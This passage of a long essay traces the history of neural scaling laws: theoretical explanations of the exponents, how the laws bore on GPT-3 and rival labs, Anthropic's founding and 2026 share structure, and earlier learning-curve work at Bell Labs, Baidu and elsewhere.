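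Kaplan proposed an explanation three months later with Utkarsh Sharma, a colleague in the physics department at Johns Hopkins. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) started from the idea that real data varies in far fewer independent ways than its raw size suggests. A photograph may have a million pixels, but a much smaller number of features, such as the position of the light, might be enough to describe what matters in it. The number of independent ways the data can vary is its intrinsic dimension, *d*, and the surface the data occupies is the data manifold.

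Suppose that a network divides this surface into *N* small regions, one per parameter, and makes a simple approximation in each. If each region has width *s*, then *N* = *s*<sup>−*d*</sup>. A flat approximation within a region is wrong by an amount proportional to *s*. A sloping one is wrong by an amount proportional to *s*², and networks built from a common component called a ReLU produce sloping pieces. The loss is roughly the square of the error, so it is proportional to *s*⁴. Substituting *s* = *N*<sup>−1/*d*</sup> gives

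*L* ∝ *N*<sup>−4/*d*</sup>, or α ≈ 4/*d*

With two dimensions, halving the width of the regions takes four times as many parameters and cuts the loss by a factor of 16. For language, the measured exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, so the same improvement would take 2⁵³ times as many parameters. The 2020 study covered a millionfold range of model sizes, which by this reasoning made the regions only 23 percent narrower. That would explain why the loss falls so slowly and why the line stays straight for so long.

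To test the formula, Sharma and Kaplan needed to measure *d* separately from α. They looked at the numbers in a trained network's final hidden layer and compared each data point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors. In two dimensions, the second neighbor is more than 10 percent farther away than the first about 83 percent of the time, but in 50 dimensions this happens less than 1 percent of the time. They could therefore estimate *d* from the distribution of the ratio between the two distances.

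The theory matched results best in artificial tasks. A randomly generated "teacher" network computed a function of 2 to 19 inputs, and "student" networks of many sizes learned to imitate it from unlimited examples. The measured dimension was almost exactly 4/α. When the researchers penalized errors by a power *p* other than 2, the exponent changed to 2*p*/*d*, as predicted. They also built teachers that added a function of three inputs to a separate function of six. The six-input part alone determined the exponent, because a network can learn the parts separately. Results from a simple image classifier also matched the theory quite well.

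For language, Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension above 90 in a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, instead of the 53 needed for an exact match. The theory allows this because 4/*d* is strictly a lower limit on the exponent, but satisfying a limit is a much weaker result than matching a value. Within a single passage of text the dimension was only about 7, so one number may not describe language. The method of measurement is also unreliable above about 20 dimensions. Sharma and Kaplan wrote that an exact match for language would have been more exciting.

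Although both of them were in a physics department, they described the underlying ideas as textbook statistics.

### Noise and resolution

Kaplan and Sharma then joined three researchers at Google to extend the theory to data as well as model size. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, distinguished two reasons why a model falls short. It may have too few parameters or examples to resolve the data surface finely, which is Sharma and Kaplan's case. Or it may already be close to an ideal limit, with only random variation keeping it away. Each can apply to data or to model size, which makes four regimes:

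| What grows | What is held fixed | Source of the remaining error | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A small model | Random variation in the sample | 1 |
| Width of the network | A small dataset | Random variation between networks | 1 |
| Data | A very large model | Coarse resolution | About 4/*d* |
| Model size | A very large dataset | Coarse resolution | About 4/*d* |

An exponent of 1 follows from very general assumptions. If the loss approaches its limit smoothly, researchers can expand it in powers of 1/*D* or 1/width, and the first term dominates. Kaplan and colleagues had called this argument speculative in 2020. Bahri and colleagues found exponents close to 1 for several kinds of networks and datasets. They used models with about a thousand parameters when they varied the amount of data, and about a hundred training examples when they varied the width.

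These conditions are far from those used to train large models. The resolution-limited regimes are closer, and the evidence there was mixed. The formula worked in teacher-student experiments, but the relation between exponent and dimension was less clear on standard image datasets. Grouping 100 kinds of object into broader categories left the exponent unchanged, while adding noise to the images changed it considerably. Both results suggest that the exponent depends more on the structure of the inputs than on the task.

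This paper uses tools from theoretical physics. Some of its derivations use the replica method, which physicists developed to study disordered magnets. Its estimate of the variation between wide networks draws partly on earlier work in which its co-author Ethan Dyer used Feynman diagrams, which help particle physicists keep track of the terms in an expansion. The paper also relies on the limit of very large networks, which Kaplan later singled out as useful.

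Later researchers have refined and applied the theory. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) argues that noise and resolution operate together, and that the factor in shortest supply has the exponent that depends on the data while the others have an exponent of 1. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) uses a measured data exponent of 0.54 for a chemistry model to infer that the model's data has an effective dimension of at least 7.4. That calculation assumes the theory is right, so it doesn't test the theory.

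### Whether the exponents come from language itself

Researchers now disagree about whether power laws in the data cause the power laws in the loss. Language has many power laws, such as Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. The tenth most common word therefore appears about a tenth as often as the most common. A model that learned common patterns before rare ones would also improve along a power law. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) connects Zipf's law to neural scaling through a chain of theorems. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) derives exact laws for a toy model that predicts each word only from the previous one, and its curves closely match experiments on real text.

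The most successful prediction of this kind came from Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. Their idea is that more data lets a model use words from further back. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance *n* between them, as *n*<sup>−β</sup>. In a dataset of *P* tokens, random noise hides any link weaker than about 1/√*P*, so the longest usable distance grows as *P*<sup>1/(2β)</sup>. Knowing more of the preceding text also makes the next token easier to guess, and the remaining uncertainty approaches its minimum as *n*<sup>−γ</sup>. Putting the two together gives an exponent for data of

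α<sub>D</sub> = γ/(2β)

For TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by AI, they measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. Ten times the data should then extend the usable distance by a factor of about 3.7 and cut the excess loss, the part above the unavoidable minimum, by 35 percent. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. Both predictions agreed, within measurement uncertainty, with the loss of models they trained from scratch.

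Cagnetta and colleagues describe this as the first theory to predict the exponents of modern language models without fitting any constants to the scaling curve. They still had to train language models to estimate γ, although several different designs gave consistent values. Their small datasets also limited the usable distance to a few tens of tokens. Current models read passages thousands of times longer, and nobody knows whether the formula holds at that length.

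Other results count against the idea that the data must contain a power law. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained Transformers to predict random walks, which move at each step to a neighboring point on a network. They found scaling laws even when correlations in the data did not follow a power law. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) proposed a geometric cause. A language model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. The average interference is inversely proportional to the number of dimensions, almost regardless of how common each feature is. Four families of openly available models fit this prediction.

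Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, went further and argued that all current language models share the same exponents. They say the excess loss has one part inversely proportional to width, another to depth, and a third to the cube root of training time. The number of parameters, *N*, is proportional to width squared times depth, so if width and depth grow together, the loss from limited size falls as *N*<sup>−1/3</sup>. The exponent for data is also one-third, and the exponent for compute is one-sixth. DeepMind's 2022 data partly supports these exponents, since the original analysis gave 0.28 for data and a later one gave 0.37. But Liu and Gore left insufficiently trained models out of their fits, and present universality as a hypothesis that still needs verification.

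With an exponent of one-third, ten times the data cuts the excess loss by 54 percent, compared with 35 percent for Cagnetta and colleagues' stories and 28 percent for their Wikipedia articles. Both theories might be right under different conditions. Cagnetta and colleagues studied models limited by a small dataset, while Liu and Gore mostly consider models that see each token once and would improve with more training steps. Training on several very different kinds of text at large scale could test whether the exponent stays the same.

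Some theorists now apply quantum field theory directly to neural networks. *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (2025) derives scaling exponents with the renormalization group, a method for calculating how the description of a system changes with the scale at which it is viewed. The most advanced physics in this history came years after the scaling laws were measured, and laboratories had already acted on the laws without it.

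### Ambition and the memory of AI winters

Anthropic's founders also make a claim about physicists' temperament. In Anthropic's film, a founder who came from physics, evidently Kaplan, traces AI researchers' caution, which he elsewhere called a "collective trauma", to the "AI winter", a period when funding and interest collapsed. The next remark in the film is that physicists are "very arrogant" and constantly talk about grand schemes. Another founder thinks that most of academia, except perhaps theoretical physics, had become averse to risk, and that AI researchers gave up this attitude only in about 2022.

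The claim is plausible, because it takes confidence to believe that a trend will continue for several more factors of ten. But the film also contains evidence against it. One founder recalls the 1939 discussions of nuclear weapons, in which the physicist Enrico Fermi resisted the idea of a bomb while two other physicists, Leo Szilard and Edward Teller, took it seriously. Clark, the former journalist, says that in 2014 he was plotting results on an image-recognition test over time and trying to get stories about them published, and that people thought he was mad. He had both the habit of looking at trends and the confidence to bet on them. So did Sutskever and Radford, who had started the GPT series and neither of whom had a physics doctorate.

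Success also affects how people remember boldness. A founder says in the film that an apparent consensus is often "herding behavior masquerading as maturity and sophistication", and that betting against it is worthwhile even if one is right only half the time. Films about the founding of successful companies leave out physicists whose equally bold bets failed.

Dan Roberts, a theoretical physicist about to join OpenAI, was asked in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Researcher Dan Roberts on What Physics Can Teach Us About AI* whether so many physicists work in AI by coincidence, because they follow one another, or because they are well suited to it. He said all three were true. Physicists who left universities used to go into quantitative finance and later into data science, and AI was the next exciting destination. He compared its pull to that of the Manhattan Project. He also mentioned a half-serious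 argument among theorists that the fastest way to answer a question in physics may be to build an AI that can answer it.

Roberts did think that training in physics suited this research. Physicists are used to moving quickly between rough theory and experiment, and large neural networks allow many experiments. The 2018 work on batch size, a rough derivation followed by wide testing, is a good example. Physicists also expect a system with a huge number of parts to behave simply as a whole, as a gas does.

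Herd behavior explains the later arrivals better than the original group. Few physicists had joined OpenAI before Kaplan and McCandlish, and friendship is the better-documented reason for their moves. Selection for ability is harder to rule out, since people as able as Amodei and Kaplan, both Hertz Fellows, might have done well in AI after training in almost any quantitative subject.

### Physics, ability and computing power

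Researchers could study scaling with little computing power. Kaplan gives the example of Andy Jones, who worked alone with perhaps a single graphics processor. Jones lacked the computing power to study Go, so he trained models on Hex, a simpler board game, and found remarkably straight lines relating training compute to skill. Sharma and Kaplan's student networks were also small. But measuring language models across a millionfold range of sizes required OpenAI's machines and its engineers' fast code. Without these, an equally talented physicist could have suggested that a power law existed, but could not have shown that it held at the scale where laboratories had to decide what to build.

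Only two theorists led the work, and both were exceptional and had the same employer, so the effect of their physics training cannot be separated from that of their general ability. A fair comparison would need equally able people from other fields with the same access to computing. Rosenfeld and colleagues come closest. They also found power laws and built a joint formula, using much smaller models, but they did not work out how to divide a compute budget between model size and training. That was the part of the 2020 paper that a laboratory could use to decide what to do next.

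That calculation combined the batch-size theory with the fitted laws, and it is the practical result most likely to have owed something to physics. But it used only calculus and a quadratic approximation, which engineers and economists also learn. The evidence supports the claim that physics gave Kaplan and McCandlish a taste for exact, general laws and practice in building them, but it doesn't show that only physicists could have found the scaling laws.

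## How the results led to GPT-3, rival models and Anthropic

OpenAI had started making its language models larger before Kaplan and McCandlish fitted a formula to them. GPT-1, released in June 2018, had 117 million parameters. GPT-2 followed in February 2019 with 1.5 billion, about 13 times as many, and GPT-3 in May 2020 with 175 billion, about 117 times as many as GPT-2. In *What just happened?*, Ngo calls GPT-1 mainly Radford and Sutskever's project, and credits Amodei with the push to GPT-2 and then GPT-3. The scaling laws came partway through this sequence, so they may help to explain why the last increase was so large, but not why OpenAI began making its models larger.

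### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

OpenAI trained GPT-1 to predict the text of books, then fine-tuned it separately for each task, such as answering questions. With GPT-2, the researchers tried skipping the fine-tuning. They gave the model five English sentences with French translations, then a sixth sentence in English, and the model continued the pattern by producing French.

In the 2023 interview, Amodei said the French translation was almost worse than looking up each word in a dictionary. He and Midha discussed how differently people took this result. Some observers saw only a bot that translated badly, while Amodei and his colleagues saw an ability that nobody had trained into the model, and no reason why it should stop improving with size.

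OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that took about 3.15 × 10²³ operations, or roughly 3,600 petaflop-days. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who follows AI research closely, wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that this was only twice OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. He put the training cost at about $5 million, which was very high for a machine-learning experiment but very low for a government science project.

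According to Ngo, Amodei led the effort to scale the training up to 10,000 V100s, Nvidia's main AI chip at the time. If each chip ran at a quarter of its top speed, together they could have done the arithmetic in about 12 days. Getting access to the chips and writing code to keep them all busy on one model must have taken much longer.

### Whether the laws caused the GPT-3 run

Midha asked Amodei why the first scaling-law experiments had made the team so confident when everyone else thought the idea was crazy. Amodei answered that for him "the moment was actually GPT-2 in 2019." Anthropic gave the laws more weight in a 2023 statement of its views on AI safety. The company dated them to 2019 and wrote that the same team then led the effort to train GPT-3, "justified in part by these results."

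Both statements could be true. Amodei was describing what convinced him, and Anthropic was describing what justified the expense. But both date from 2023, when GPT-3 was already famous, so the order of events is a useful check:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2018 | OpenAI releases GPT-1 |
| About 2018 | Amodei writes his unreleased case for the "big blob of compute" |
| February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2 |
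| March 2019 | OpenAI sets up a for-profit company that can take investment |
| July 2019 | Microsoft agrees to invest $1 billion in OpenAI |
| During 2019 | The group develops the scaling laws, by Anthropic's account |
| January 2020 | Kaplan and colleagues publish the laws |
| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper |

OpenAI's leaders had therefore been raising money for much larger computations before the laws were public, and perhaps before they were discovered. Gwern says OpenAI changed its corporate form because it had no rich patron like Google and had to earn or borrow the means to scale. The January paper can't have started GPT-3, because four months is too short a time to plan, build and write up such a project from scratch, although the same results, circulating inside the company during 2019, could have influenced it.

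The scaling laws most clearly influenced GPT-3's size relative to its training data. Brown and his co-authors wrote in the GPT-3 paper that they had relied on the scaling-law analysis to train much larger models on many fewer tokens than was usual. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. Without the laws, the team might have spent the same budget on a smaller model and more text, which DeepMind's researchers later found to be the better choice.

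The team did not follow the formula exactly, however. For GPT-3's compute, the January fit gives a model of about 500 billion parameters trained on about 100 billion tokens. OpenAI built one about a third of that size and trained it on three times as much text. Perhaps a larger model would have been too awkward to run, or the researchers didn't trust an extrapolation so far beyond their measurements.

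The laws made it easier to defend a single hundredfold jump in scale, though OpenAI probably would have wanted to build GPT-3 without them. A manager asking for millions of dollars could say in advance roughly what loss the model would reach. How much this mattered to the people who approved the spending is unknown, and only internal proposals and budgets from 2019 could settle it.

### What the laws predicted about GPT-3

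The January law for compute forecast the loss well. It gives a loss of about 1.77 for a run of GPT-3's size, close to the 1.73 that Gwern calculated from the trend in the GPT-3 paper. The two teams used different text datasets, so the match is looser than it looks, but the curve had clearly not flattened.

Measured in natural logarithms, GPT-3 cut GPT-2's loss by a quarter, from about 2.3 to 1.73. Gwern also wrote that GPT-3 had halved the loss, from about 3.3, but that figure uses logarithms to base 2. The change in what the model could do therefore came from a smaller improvement in prediction than his essay suggests.

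Nobody had forecast those abilities from the loss. Gwern knew of no one who had predicted quantitatively what GPT-3 would be able to do, or who could say what abilities the next reduction in loss would bring. Amodei told Midha that GPT-3's Python programming surprised him, because the conventional wisdom was that such models couldn't reason at all. The programs were simple, and the model may have memorized much of what it wrote, but it could also apply Python in new situations.

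OpenAI had made no special effort to teach the model Python, which by Amodei's estimate made up between 0.1 and 1 percent of the web pages the team had collected. He concluded that adding more code and compute was bound to help. This new reason to keep scaling came from reading what the model wrote rather than from the fitted curves.

### The decision to publish

The January 2020 paper gave OpenAI's competitors the same scaling curves OpenAI had. Ngo retracted his charge against Amodei because commenters told him about the six-month delay and a report that Amodei had opposed publishing the paper.

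The journalist Karen Hao reported in February 2020 that OpenAI had kept the results secret for six months because it saw them as its main competitive advantage. Six months before publication was late July 2019. Henighan joined the company that month, and the paper includes experiments he ran. OpenAI was therefore probably withholding the central results rather than a finished paper, which fits Anthropic's date of 2019.

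The report of Amodei's opposition is second-hand, and Ngo suspected that the anonymous source had been too kind to Amodei. Even if the report is accurate, it doesn't explain why he was opposed. He might have feared speeding up a dangerous technology or wanted OpenAI to keep its lead. The evidence is enough to drop the original accusation, but not to establish that Amodei showed restraint.

Ngo also thinks that the paper did a lot to alert academic researchers to the possibility of artificial general intelligence. If so, the effect wasn't immediate. Gwern had read the scaling papers and was far more sympathetic to them than most, but he suspected that the curves were starting to bend and that by 100 billion parameters further scaling might be hard to justify. He changed his mind when he saw GPT-3's results, and many other readers also seem to have doubted the forecasts until then.

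### Geoffrey Irving and the start of Gopher

Ngo, who worked at DeepMind from 2018, recalls that its leaders paid relatively little attention to GPT-1 and GPT-2, which they saw as engineering projects. Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, and David Silver, who led much of its work on games, had strong scientific views about which algorithms would lead to general intelligence. The few people there who thought seriously about general intelligence mostly believed that an AI needed some kind of body, at least a simulated one. For a while, one team was developing Gaia, a huge virtual world where agents were to learn by hunting and eating one another. As far as Ngo remembers, DeepMind's only language research in 2018 and 2019 also took place in game-like worlds, where researchers taught simulated characters to follow instructions.

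Irving then moved from OpenAI to DeepMind. In the passage of *The Infinity Machine* that Ngo quotes, Mallaby writes that Irving knew OpenAI had developed models more than ten times larger than GPT-2. He could not tell his new colleagues this, but he could tell them they needed to do better. He also reproduced for them an argument he had written at OpenAI, "Language Is Enough." Hassabis doubted the value of language that had no connection to the physical world. Irving replied that people have that connection and that their writing contains what they have learned from it.

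In 2020 Irving and his colleague Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. The company published the 280-billion-parameter model in December 2021. Others took over the scaling while Irving led Sparrow, a chatbot that his team trained with human feedback. Hassabis later said he had expected this training to fail because it seemed too easy.

Mallaby and Ngo both present Irving's arrival as the turning point, and Ngo was in a position to watch. But Irving did not have to persuade everyone. Jan Leike, then on DeepMind's safety team, had given a talk in 2019 that predicted general intelligence within about six years, partly on the basis of scaling, and Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, was sympathetic. Irving brought them inside knowledge of what a rival had already built. He had it before GPT-3 was public, so DeepMind could have gained this knowledge by hiring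 one well-informed researcher even if the scaling laws had been kept secret.

### The reception of GPT-3

OpenAI released the GPT-3 paper without a blog post or a press campaign. Gwern, who was writing at the time, saw little interest and much sneering from researchers. In Gwern (2022), *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he recalled a consensus that the paper was disappointing, because a model more than a hundred times larger had brought only moderate gains on standard tests. He thought the tests missed GPT-3's new ability to learn a task from a few examples in its input, and samples of its writing impressed him far more than its scores.

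On October 26, 2020, 152 days after the release, he noted that nobody else had announced a language model larger than Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters and predated GPT-3. He excluded models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Google Brain and DeepMind had the chips, budgets and staff to build a larger model, but he thought they lacked the conviction. Google Brain wanted results it could soon put into products, and DeepMind expected to rebuild the abilities of a brain one part at a time. OpenAI couldn't compete on those terms, so it had less to lose by betting everything on scale.

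This explanation fits Ngo's memories of DeepMind, but Gwern was judging from outside and did not know about DeepMind's work on Gopher, which began that same year. The lack of published rival models was poor evidence of what rival labs were doing. Gwern also thought it unlikely that many organizations would change their approach, much less start an arms race.

Opinion of GPT-3 improved within about six months. By then, OpenAI had let some outside users try the model, their samples had circulated for months, and the paper had won a best-paper award. In May 2022, Gwern listed the rival models Gopher, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and one that Facebook was releasing to the public. He complained that researchers who had called GPT-3 a waste of money now called its results obvious.

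The big companies still kept their best models away from the public, and he predicted that fear of bad publicity would make them continue. In a later note he called this his most important wrong prediction. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its popularity frightened Google into merging Google Brain with DeepMind and ordering the combined laboratory to build a competitor, Gemini. The scaling laws and GPT-3 had persuaded laboratories to train large models, but the companies that owned the laboratories made those models their first priority only after ChatGPT succeeded.

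### The founding of Anthropic

By then the people who had measured the laws were competing with OpenAI. Midha recalls that about three years before the 2023 interview, Amodei and Tom Brown called to say they were thinking of starting Anthropic. He asked how much money they needed, and Amodei said "like $500." Midha took this to mean $500,000 and thought he could find it, but Amodei meant $500 million.

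The size of the request makes sense given the group's own results. If GPT-3 cost $5 million to train, as Gwern estimated, the money would have paid for one run with a hundred times the compute and nothing else. The January law predicts that such a run would lower the loss by about a fifth. A laboratory that expected progress to come from a new algorithm could have started with far less money.

In 2023 Amodei put the cost of the most expensive models at about $100 million, and expected several companies to spend about $1 billion on a model the next year and perhaps $10 billion in 2025. He also explained DeepMind's revised rule for dividing up compute, under which model size and the amount of data each grow as the square root of the compute budget. With a hundred times the compute, the model should be ten times larger, compared with 29 times larger under the 2020 rule. The smaller model is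 much cheaper to run for customers, which helps a company that hopes to sell access to its models.

Ngo criticizes how Anthropic used its independence. Its first paper, "A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" (2021), argued that highly capable general AI had not previously been available to study and that, now it was, researchers should work on aligning it directly. Ngo objects that the researchers were creating a new assistant so that they could work on making it safe, rather than making an existing one safer. He also writes that Amodei had intended Anthropic not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities, never said so publicly, and later began pushing that frontier. That intention is hard to verify because nobody wrote it down, though Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot in 2022 is consistent with it.

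### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

Predicting text gives researchers a loss that falls smoothly, but reinforcement learning usually doesn't. A program may fail at a game for most of its training and then suddenly start to win, so its score can jump even if its skill has been growing steadily.

Andy Jones, the independent researcher who worked on the board game Hex, avoided the problem by measuring skill with Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict who will win. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), he found that a program trained with twice its opponent's compute won about two games in three. He also varied the board size, up to nine by nine cells, and could predict results on larger boards from experiments on smaller ones, which took less compute.

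Jones also found that a Hex program can make up for less training by searching through more possible moves before it plays. A tenfold increase in training compute could replace about a fifteenfold increase in search compute. Laboratories now face the same trade-off with language models that reason at length before they answer. Jones later joined Anthropic.

Schulman helped extend the method to games without an opponent. In *Scaling Laws for Single-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), he, Jacob Hilton and Jie Tang replaced the raw score with the smallest amount of compute that any model in the family needed to reach it. Performance measured this way followed power laws in model size and amount of practice, and the best model size again grew as a power of the compute. This measure is smooth partly by definition, even when the score jumps, so a researcher who wants to know when a program will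 start winning has to convert the prediction back into a score.

For language models, the curve seems to have a different shape. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues used more than 400,000 processor-hours to measure how often models solved problems after different amounts of reinforcement learning. Success rates rose along an S-shaped curve toward a ceiling. Some training methods had higher ceilings than others, while many of the details that researchers argue about only changed how quickly a model reached its ceiling. They correctly predicted the final result of one 100,000-processor-hour run from its early part.

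Kaplan's habit of treating a broken trend as a sign of faulty training is harder to apply when performance has a ceiling. Sudden flattening is a good reason to look for a bug when researchers expect a power law, but if they expect the curve to level off anyway, they first have to work out whether the run has a fault, has reached the limit of its method or has run out of problems that are hard enough.

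### The founders' position in 2026

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026. Wise (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO Live* that seven people, including Dario Amodei, belong to a company called Founder LLC. Founder LLC will own a single Class F share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes, so ordinary investors, who will get one vote per share, can never outvote it. Lichtenberg (2026) counted five classes of common stock in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, only one of which is for sale.

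The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the full filing that the founders could overrule the trust with the employees' support and would largely run the company while they stayed. According to Lichtenberg, their special vote ends once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. It would therefore continue if only Amodei, Kaplan and McCandlish remained.

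Benjamin Mann is not one of the seven founders who will control Anthropic, but the company said it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder" (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

The filing also indicates how much the founders' bet on compute has grown. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. He describes its core business plan as "closing the loop," or using AI to build better AI, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

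## Who else was close to the same results

Researchers had been fitting power laws to machine learning systems for more than 25 years when Kaplan and colleagues did so for large language models. By the end of 2019, other groups had published a scaling law for training data and a joint formula for data and model size, and NVIDIA and Google had built language models larger than GPT-2. Nobody outside OpenAI had published a rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and data. OpenAI's rule turned out to be wrong, and DeepMind corrected it in 2022.

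### Learning curves in the early 1990s

Around 1990, physicists were already calculating learning curves, which show how a model's error falls as it trains on more examples. In April 1992 Sebastian Seung, Haim Sompolinsky and Naftali Tishby published "Statistical Mechanics of Learning from Examples" in *Physical Review A*. They treated a network's parameters like the interacting parts of a magnet, and calculated the error a typical network would make after a given number of examples. The mathematician Shun-ichi Amari and others did related work. According to *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), these theories predicted that error would fall as a power of the number of examples, usually with an exponent of 0.5 or 1.

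These calculations described small, idealized networks and greatly overestimated how quickly real networks improve with more data. With an exponent of 0.5, ten times the data cuts the error by 68 percent, but Hestness and colleagues measured a cut of about 14 percent for networks that predict words.

Researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories had a more practical aim, which was to avoid training poor classifiers on large databases, since that took a lot of computation. In *Learning Curves* (1993), Cortes, Jackel and colleagues trained each candidate on small parts of the database, fitted a curve of the form *a* + *b*/*n*<sup>α</sup> to its error after *n* examples, and extended the curve to predict its error after training on the full database. They showed that the method worked for networks with one layer and with several, and their examples included reading handwritten digits. At least three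 of the five researchers, Lawrence Jackel, Sara Solla and John Denker, were physicists by training.

Kaplan and colleagues later used fitted curves for the same purpose, to make a forecast with little compute before a run that needed much more. But the Bell Labs group extrapolated only in the amount of data, over tens of thousands of examples, and had no law for model size or compute. The constant *a* stands for the error that no amount of data removes. In *Method and apparatus for determining the limit on learning machine accuracy*, Cortes and Jackel patented a way to find how much of that error comes from poor data.

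### Baidu's measurements in 2017

In December 2017, Hestness and eight colleagues at Baidu published learning curves for modern neural networks in four fields. They divided each dataset into portions, each about twice as large as the one before, and searched for the model size that did best on each portion. The experiments took about 50 years of processor time, spread over many graphics processors. These are the exponents they found, with the effect of a tenfold increase in data calculated from each:

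| Task | Network | Measure of error | Exponent for data | Cut in error from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating German into English | LSTM | Wrong tokens | 0.128 | 26% |
| Predicting words | LSTM | Loss | 0.066 | 14% |
| Predicting words | Recurrent highway network | Loss | 0.070 | 15% |
| Predicting characters | Recurrent highway network | Loss | 0.094 | 19% |
| Classifying photographs | ResNet | Wrong labels | 0.309 | 51% |
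| Recognizing speech | Deep Speech 2 | Wrong characters | 0.299 | 50% |
| Recognizing speech | Attention model | Wrong characters | 0.296 | 49% |

The amount of data typically varied by a factor of several hundred. It ranged from 0.1 to 40 percent of a billion-word collection for word prediction, and from 1 to 800 images of each kind of object for photographs. The largest model had 193 million parameters.

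For both words and speech, two very different networks gave nearly the same exponent. Hestness and colleagues concluded that a better design shifts the line down but doesn't make it steeper. They named a steeper line as a goal for future research, as Kaplan would years later. They also recommended using the line to find faults. When their word predictors departed from it, they took this as a sign that the training settings needed more work, and better settings brought the models back to the trend or just above it.

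The Baidu paper also has a law relating model size to data, though not to loss. For word prediction, the size of the best LSTM grew as the amount of data raised to the power 0.69, so ten times the data called for about five times the parameters. Kaplan and colleagues instead estimated that ten times the data is enough to keep a model 22 times larger from overfitting. The two results aren't quite comparable, because Baidu's researchers looked for the best model for each dataset and OpenAI's looked for the largest model each dataset could support. Still, the Baidu paper would have given a laboratory reason to collect much more data as its models grew, which DeepMind also recommended in 2022.

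The main gap in Hestness and colleagues' work was that they didn't fit error against compute or ask when to stop training, although they pointed out that their curves could help an organization estimate how much computing it would need to reach a given accuracy. They used LSTMs and other older networks. Their largest runs took up to six weeks, and they often ran out of memory.

### Amodei's connection to the Baidu paper

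The 2017 paper drew on Amodei's work at Baidu, though he is not one of its authors and had left the company more than two years before it came out. One of the networks in the table, Deep Speech 2, is the speech recognizer that Amodei and his colleagues had built, and Hestness and colleagues trained it on 11,940 hours of speech from that project. Greg Diamos, who had urged Baidu to hire Amodei, co-wrote both the 2017 paper and the Deep Speech 2 paper. Hestness and colleagues also cite the Deep Speech 2 paper for an earlier power law, because its 68-million-parameter model had made fewer errors as the training data grew.

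*Did China's Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?*, a news article on the dispute over credit, reports that Amodei says he first saw the pattern in late 2014. He made this claim on a podcast about ten years later, but the Deep Speech 2 paper supports it.

Others also brought experience from Baidu to OpenAI. Heewoo Jun, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, also co-wrote the October 2020 OpenAI study that extended the laws to images and video. Rewon Child, who had worked on speech recognition at Baidu, helped write the fast Transformer code for the January paper. Baidu's data law and OpenAI's therefore came from overlapping groups of people, and Amodei was not OpenAI's only source of knowledge about Baidu's work.

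### A joint formula in September 2019

Rosenfeld and colleagues filled one of the gaps in the Baidu paper. They observed that Hestness and colleagues had shown that a power law existed but couldn't predict how a particular model would perform. They also noted that the earlier work had needed a resource-intensive search for the best model at every scale. Rosenfeld's group instead chose one rule for enlarging a network, usually by making it wider, and kept the other settings fixed. They tested 42 to 49 combinations of model size and data size for each dataset.

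Their sum of power laws in data and model size, *s* = *an*<sup>−α</sup> + *bm*<sup>−β</sup> + *c*, grows without limit for a tiny model or dataset. To keep the error from rising above that of random guessing, they converted the sum with a second formula:

error = ε₀*s* / √(*s*² + η²)

Here ε₀ is the error of random guessing, and the constant η sets the point where learning begins. The error is close to ε₀ when *s* is much larger than η, and becomes proportional to *s*, following the power laws, when *s* is much smaller.

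Rosenfeld and colleagues' formula fitted six image datasets and three text datasets, with an average error below 1 percent. In the language tests, model size varied by a factor of about 4,000 and the amount of data by a factor of 32. But the largest language model had 41 million parameters, and the largest text dataset had 100 million words. OpenAI's models were up to 37 times larger, and its text collection was about 160 times larger. The formula also had no term for compute or for the length of training.

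This looks like a simultaneous discovery. The paper appeared four months before OpenAI's, but OpenAI probably had its central results by about July 2019, and the two groups chose different formulas.

Researchers at Google also came close to OpenAI's earlier work on batch size. In November 2018, a month before McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei published their paper, Christopher Shallue and colleagues reported how the number of training steps falls as the batch grows. They found the same diminishing returns, and the largest useful batch varied widely between tasks. But they had no quantity like the noise scale to predict that limit.

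### Larger language models without a scaling law

Other companies were meanwhile building language models larger than GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters:

| Model | Organization | Announced | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | NVIDIA | August 2019 | 8.3 billion |
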